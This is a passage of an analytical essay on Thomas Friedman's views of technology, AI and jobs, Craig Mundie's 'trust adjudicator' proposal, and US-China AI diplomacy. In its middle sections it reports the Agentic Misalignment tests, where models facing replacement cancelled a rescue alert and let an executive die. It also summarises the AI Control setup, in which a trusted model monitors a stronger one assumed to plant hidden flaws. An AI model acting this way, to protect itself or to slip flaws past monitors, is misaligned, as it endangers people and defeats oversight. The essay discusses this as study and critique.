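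If this view is right, the damage should appear first among young people, who have the least experience to offer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in less exposed ones. That leaves the exposed group 19 percent behind, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

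Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a pattern, not proof of cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But government records show something similar. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately, which raises doubt about whether AI was the cause, because fewer than one in twenty American firms were using AI even a year later.

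Remote work is another possible explanation, because jobs that people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler argue for this explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), using data on 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries, and call it premature to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work. The two teams use different data and methods, and the question remains open.

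In France, young workers are starting and leaving fewer permanent jobs, especially in the occupations most exposed to AI. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in those occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, which covered a study by the central bank and the business school HEC Paris. But young workers' permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often in exposed jobs and 6 percent less often in the others, which left firms with fewer places to fill. Banque de France's summary, *Generative AI*, adds that total employment at firms that use AI heavily has not differed significantly from that at other firms.

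In Canada, employment generally grew through 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that hiring also fell regardless of exposure, which points to causes such as the trade dispute with the United States. A second Statistics Canada study, from November, also found little evidence that AI had reduced youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In Norway, Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono studied data back to 2015 and could not attribute changes in the job market to AI either, though Iacono sees signs that entry into exposed jobs may get harder, as quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*.

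These studies disagree about young workers, but none of them finds that AI has cut total employment. On that point, the evidence so far favors Friedman over the pessimists. But Amodei's deadline is years away, and the American gap is still widening.

The American and French results also show a gap in Friedman's plan. AT&T's bargain covers only people who already work there. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, those who miss out have no employer to publish a list of skills for them or pay their fees. A promise to consider existing staff first for new jobs makes their position slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This supports Friedman's faith in human skills, but a 22-year-old can get that kind of knowledge only from a first job.

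### Wall people and eye people

Friedman never thought training would be enough, and he puts most of his hope in local communities. He describes them with an image from Brandi Carlile's song "The Eye", which is about dancing in a hurricane while standing in its eye. The hurricane represents the three accelerations. "Wall people", among whom he counted Donald Trump, want to keep the storm out. "Eye people" want healthy communities that move with the storm and draw energy from it, but keep a calm center. He called the book a manifesto for the eye people.

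Friedman describes his hometown, St. Louis Park, as a successful example of what he calls the eye of the hurricane, a community that gives people stability amid rapid change. Between about 1953 and 1956, Jewish families moved together from the north side of Minneapolis to St. Louis Park, the one suburb that had enough houses and no covenants to keep them out. The town had been entirely Christian and became about 20 percent Jewish, and over some thirty years the two groups learned to live together. Friedman credits local leaders, who earned people's trust and could then attempt more, including an ambitious public high school. By 2017, he said, that school was about half white Christian and 30 percent Somali and African American, and *The Washington Post* ranked it fifth in Minnesota.

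Larger studies support part of Friedman's case. In 2022, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied the Facebook friendships of 72 million Americans to learn why poor children rise further economically in some places than in others. The best predictor they found was the share of poor people's friends who were better off. Volunteering and close-knit circles of friends, which are closer to what most people mean by a healthy community, were much weaker predictors. So the mixing in St. Louis Park may have done more good than its civic spirit.

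Relying on towns is risky because an economic shock can weaken the town itself. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose factories lost out to Chinese imports after the 1990s, and found that wages and employment were still depressed a decade or more later. When a main employer closes, which Friedman's favorite suburb has never had to face, a town has less tax money for schools just as more people need them.

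A similar objection applies to his advice for workers. He tells them to "work harder, regularly reinvent yourself" and never stop studying, which AT&T employees do in the evenings. Someone with small children or a second job will find that harder than a single engineer, and neither of them chose the pace of change. Friedman recalls a Minnesota congressman's remark that a white man there in the 1950s needed "a plan to fail," and says that everyone now needs a plan to succeed and must update it every six months.

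Friedman calls in the book for new social contracts between workers and employers, students and colleges, and citizens and governments. His national platform also includes health insurance that does not depend on a job. He is therefore not asking individuals and towns to manage alone, but the contract he describes in most detail is AT&T's, under which the company chose which skills workers should learn and could still cut their jobs.

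## How the framework shaped his view of generative AI and its risks

Friedman's later warnings about AI start from the book's chapter on ethics, "Is God in Cyberspace?" An audience member in Portland, Oregon, asked him that question in 1999, when he was promoting an earlier book. Friedman had no answer, so he called Tzvi Marx, a Talmud scholar in Amsterdam. Marx told him that Judaism has two ideas of God. In one, God strikes down evil, and that God is plainly absent from the internet. In the other, God appears in how people behave, so people who want God in cyberspace have to bring him there by how they act.

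Friedman returned to the story because of what individuals could now do. He told the Carnegie Council that in 1945 the world entered a period in which one country could kill everyone. He thought it was now entering a period in which one person could do so, while everyone together could feed, house, clothe and educate the whole planet. He concluded that people with such powers had better follow the Golden Rule, which they learn in strong families and healthy communities. He knew this sounded naive, and told his audience that "naïveté is the new realism."

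The argument is incomplete because, if one person can kill everyone, persuading nearly everyone to be good is not enough. If the Golden Rule fails to reach one person in a million, it leaves out 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Such a threat also calls for limits on what any one person can do, and Friedman proposed none in the talk. He also did not explain how one person could kill everyone. In his columns on generative AI, he gradually identifies both a weapon and a form of control.

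### What he carried over from the book

Friedman rarely makes the connection between his 2016 framework and his view of AI explicit. His main AI columns from March 2023 to May 2026 never name the 2016 book, and they cite only one of his earlier books, *The World Is Flat*. Readers have to infer the connection from his wording, which is sometimes almost identical to the 2016 book's.

In March 2023 Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who had given Friedman the word "supernova", showed him GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It summarized the mission of Planet Word, a museum founded by Friedman's wife, in English, Arabic and Mandarin, then as a Shakespearean sonnet, and then as a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet. Friedman barely slept that night. In a column that The Irish Times ran as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once*, he called this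 a "Promethean moment", meaning an invention so large that people have to change everything, not just one thing. He named the new era "The Age of Acceleration, Amplification and Democratization."

That is the book's phrase with two nouns added, and both nouns name ideas already in the book. Amplification is its "power of one", and democratization is the spread of cheap, powerful tools through the supernova. Friedman's best new evidence was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Decades of experiments had revealed about 194,000 structures, and in 2022 AlphaFold's database grew to more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many.

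Two months later, in *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes* (2023), Friedman paired AI with climate change. The boxes are recognizably Moore's law and Mother Nature, and he ends much as he ended the ethics chapter, arguing that the Golden Rule has to spread as widely as AI does. The column's most useful point is that different fears call for opposite policies. People who mainly fear losing to China want AI to go faster. People who want everyone to share in it may publish the code, which terrorists could then use. People who fear a superintelligence with its own goals want to stop development at once. Friedman favored careful regulation but did not say which fear should take priority.

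His answer to such conflicts is the "complex adaptive coalition", which extends the book's call for politics outside left and right. In 2023 its members were business, government, social entrepreneurs, educators, competing superpowers and moral philosophers. By November 2025 he had added labor, philanthropists, innovators and regulators, and dropped the superpowers and philosophers. He names the members but does not say who would bring them together or what would happen when they disagreed, as they would over the very trade-offs he set out so well in 2023.

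The later list comes from *Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?*, in which Friedman adopted "Polycene", a word Mundie coined from the Greek for "many". The book was mainly about speed, while the Polycene is about how many people, machines, states and crises now act on one another. The column reuses parts of the book, including its description of cyberspace as a place where everyone is connected and no one is in charge. It also returns to St. Louis Park, whose mayor is now Nadia Mohamed, a 29-year-old Somali American who went to Friedman's old high school. Her election is a good sign for the suburb's second round of inclusion, though it does not settle whether that effort has worked.

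The new word also leads him into mistakes. He describes chips as moving from "binary to poly" because they now do thousands of calculations in parallel, but parallel chips still work in zeros and ones. Polymathic AI, "polycrisis" and "polyamorous" alliances share a prefix, but not necessarily a cause. He is more convincing on Syria, where he reported before the civil war. Drought drove farmers into cities that already had high food prices and too few jobs, and there they watched the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia on their phones. That account shows how one pressure led to the next, and it would have fitted easily into the 2016 book.

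In May 2026 Friedman finally described a weapon, writing in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026) that two men in a cave with a laptop, the latest AI models and a satellite connection could attack any society's critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI had found their newest models so good at exploiting software flaws that they limited who could use them. This threat is a more modest and more believable version of the ethics chapter's lone destroyer, since a blackout is far less severe than extinction. But software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Much therefore depends on whether repairs reach hospitals and power companies before attackers do, which is a small, measurable case of the adaptation gap.

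### From helper to "new species"

Friedman's view of what AI is changed more than his ethics did. In the book, he saw it mainly as intelligent assistance that would keep workers employable. In March 2023, he described it as a "dual use" technology that could be a tool or a weapon, and he worried that private companies controlled it. In October 2024, in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.*, he expected computers to soon have superior "minds of their own". By September 2025, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he had adopted Mundie's description of superintelligent machines as a new species.

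In the same column he called AI the first "quadruple-use" technology. A person can use a robot to mow a neighbor's lawn or to tear it up. If the robot can also decide on its own to do either, there are four uses. The term separates two dangers that need different defenses, because arresting people who misuse robots does not stop a robot from doing damage on its own.

The word "species" is less helpful. Mundie told the podcast 3 Takeaways that people should work out rules for living with AI, as they have with animals and one another. But companies design, train and copy AI models and can withdraw them, which is not how anyone lives with another species. Friedman needs only the narrower claim that an AI system may take harmful actions nobody requested.

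Friedman quoted as evidence a Bloomberg article about tests run by researchers working with Anthropic. The researchers told leading models that an executive planned to replace them with a model with different goals. In the test scenario, the executive then lay unconscious in a server room with lethal heat and oxygen levels, and the models could cancel the rescue alert. More than half canceled it, although their instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Friedman concluded that AI models are getting better at "scheming against us."

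Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who published the tests as *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025, drew a more careful conclusion. They had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm. They thought the server-room scenario highly unlikely in real life and said they had seen no such behavior in models in actual use. A single round of tests also cannot show that models are getting better at scheming, and these models wrote out their reasons, so they hardly hid their goals. It is still alarming that models from several companies reasoned their way to letting a person die, against their instructions. The tests make the third and fourth uses of Friedman's robot a real possibility, but they don't show how often those uses would occur.

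Friedman also changed his mind, apparently without noticing, about who should make moral decisions. In 2017 he complained to the Carnegie Council that "we're letting algorithms make moral judgments" that people should make. YouTube's software had put beer advertisements on Islamic State videos, and Uber's had raised fares during a terrorist attack in Sydney. By 2025 he was arguing that human oversight is too slow and that software has to judge whether an action is ethical before a machine carries it out. Astro Teller's remedy for the adaptation gap was for people to learn faster and govern smarter, but Friedman now wants machines to do much of the governing.

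### Mundie's trust adjudicator

Friedman readily credits the plan to Mundie. In *Genesis* (2024), written with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, Mundie described two alignment problems, aligning AI with human values and aligning countries with one another. He told Friedman that year that people could not supervise machines that would outsmart them, so builders had to put the values into the machines themselves.

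Developers would install the "trust adjudicator" in every AI system, where it would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the machine had started it. It would first check the action against the written laws of the country concerned, such as those against theft, murder and fraud. Where no law applied, it would apply *doxa*, a Greek term that Friedman uses for widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for life. For example, if an artificial hip made in China tried to send data on an American patient's movements to a server abroad, the adjudicator would check American privacy law and block the transfer if the law forbade it.

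Mundie had listed a further standard, natural law, in *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (2025). The term usually means moral rules that hold whatever a legislature decides. Friedman leaves it out. Without it, nothing in the adjudicator can overrule a bad law if shared principles apply only where no law applies.

Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to see whether it could learn such principles. Friedman likes the idea because he learned not to lie from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree. Mundie called the experiment small but promising. But Friedman reports no test scores and no comparison with a model that lacked the extra training. That comparison would be essential, because the original training data of large models probably includes most famous fables. A harder test would use cases in which two principles conflict, such as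 a lie that saves a life.

For the diplomatic half, Mundie wants three working groups of Americans and Chinese, modeled on nuclear arms talks. One would work out how to apply the trust system to different AI models, another would draft the laws and regulations, and the third would persuade other countries to join and protect against those that refused. Countries outside this "zone of trusted AI" could not trade or connect with those inside it.

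Friedman also expects trade to push the United States and China to negotiate. If every product contains AI that gathers data, he argues, every product will raise the fears that led Washington to act against TikTok. He joked to economists in Beijing that he had dreamed of 2030, when America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce. This is his best argument for cooperation because it depends on the two countries' interest in trade rather than their goodwill.

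### Who checks the checker?

Friedman concedes that the plan may be impossible, and he invites better ideas. The hardest practical problem is that anyone who downloads an open model can run a copy without the adjudicator. A company that sells artificial hips would obey the rules to keep its customers, but the two terrorists in the cave would have no such reason to comply. The plan is therefore much stronger as a safety standard for traded goods than as a defense against terrorism, although Friedman offers it as both.

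An adjudicator that can judge a machine smarter than any human would have to be very capable, and someone would then have to check it too. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested a more modest arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). A weaker but trusted model reviewed code from a stronger model, which was assumed to be trying to insert hidden flaws, and people inspected a small number of suspicious cases. This arrangement keeps humans involved and assumes that the monitor will sometimes fail. Mundie's principle that only AI can regulate AI would be easier to accept if it included both features.

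Differences between national laws raise another difficulty. Criticizing the government is legal in the United States but can lead to prison in China. Friedman says neither country would have to adopt the other's laws, which makes an agreement easier to imagine. But the adjudicator in a Chinese device would then enforce censorship, probably more thoroughly than any police force could.

The comparison with arms control is awkward too. Friedman points out that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI and almost anyone can use it. Inspectors also can't count copies of a program the way they count missiles. In May 2026 he partly addressed this by asking Washington and Beijing to work with an "I7" of seven American and Chinese companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mundie seems to want companies to move before governments do. His episode of a podcast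 on AI governance, The Trajectory's *Co-Evolution with AI*, is subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later."

Friedman can fairly be criticized for depending on Mundie, who has been his guide to computing since 2004. In these columns, Mundie gives the demonstration, makes the forecast, names the era and designs the remedy. He was still advising Microsoft in 2024 and sits on the board of Planet Word. Friedman discloses all this, and Mundie does not sound like an industry promoter when he compares the spread of AI to "handing out nuclear weapons on street corners." But the columns include no expert who has examined the adjudicator and thinks it would fail, and its only opponent in the September 2025 column is an imaginary reader who asks Friedman whether he is crazy.

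### Washington and Beijing

In October 2024 Friedman called Donald Trump "intellectually and temperamentally unsuited" to build a global alliance on AI. By May 2026 he was asking Trump and Xi Jinping to start one. He wrote that their Beijing summit "could be" the most significant meeting of American and Chinese leaders since Nixon met Mao in 1972 if they agreed to work together on AI. Quillette's *Taiwan in the Balance* (2026) dropped the "could be" and presented the line as his verdict. Citing fears for Taiwan, it expressed hope that he was wrong. Mundie had meanwhile reduced his request to cooperation between the two countries "if only on this narrow issue" of cyberattacks by AI agents.

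Marc Thiessen's *The AI danger that matters most* (2026) uses Friedman's premise of acceleration to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage, and it quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who says that better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Friedman can reply that he never asked for a freeze and expects both countries to keep racing. A lead also does not protect a country from criminals who use its own models. But a check on every action would take time and computing power, and each side would suspect the other of skipping it.

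Others doubt that China would agree, or that it matters so much. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi telling Trump that if Americans fear losing control of their AI, they should do something about it themselves. Harsanyi (2026), in *China is not our peer*, rejects the idea that the two powers are equal, which Friedman assumes when he calls China a "true peer" of the United States.

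Other serious commentators hold views similar to Friedman's. Gina Raimondo, who as commerce secretary restricted sales of advanced chips to China, argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) for beating China on the technology while working with it on the risks. This is nearly Friedman's "co-opetition". The writer Robert Wright makes a more general argument in his book *Nonzero* (2000) that technology keeps drawing people into situations where they win or lose together, so nations need to govern more things jointly. In *Trump's Accidental Triumph in Beijing*, published in the Nonzero newsletter, he took the May summit as a sign that America's time as the only superpower is over. If both views are right, the United States cannot simply impose rules for AI.

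On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Argentina's La Nación published a column by Friedman under the title *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry"). It opens with Trump's prediction in early 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April. Friedman urged the two presidents to contain AI before a crisis forced them to act too late. They did not take his advice, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action." According to Goddard (2026), in *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, a former Trump official had told Politico beforehand that there was no AI deal to be had.

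Smaller agreements have done better. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required neither a shared philosophy nor new software. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise accept that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two still have plenty to discuss. By November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, the two governments had held an AI dialogue and made it a formal bilateral mechanism. The article repeats a description of the dialogue as their first on AI, although officials from both countries had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

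Mundie's wider project is now based at Stanford University, where he and Friedman presented it on January 20, 2026. The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) describes a new Stanford initiative across several departments to study ways of establishing trust in AI. Sandy Pentland, a Stanford fellow, reports on related work in *Trusted AI* (2026). He and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are working out the details of a US-China agreement on AI agents in trade and finance. The aim is to stop criminals from exploiting the agents and to keep legal agents from setting off bank runs or market crashes.

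Pentland expects this to go faster than any agreement on values, because traders and bankers have had centuries to settle how to do business. Engineers can specify whether an agent may move money much more easily than whether it respects human life. Pentland hopes the practical work will later help with the harder moral questions, which reverses the order of Friedman's argument since 2016. Friedman still expects something larger, and he predicted that both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027 in a column that El País of Uruguay published in November 2026, *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* ("The big change coming in US-China relations").
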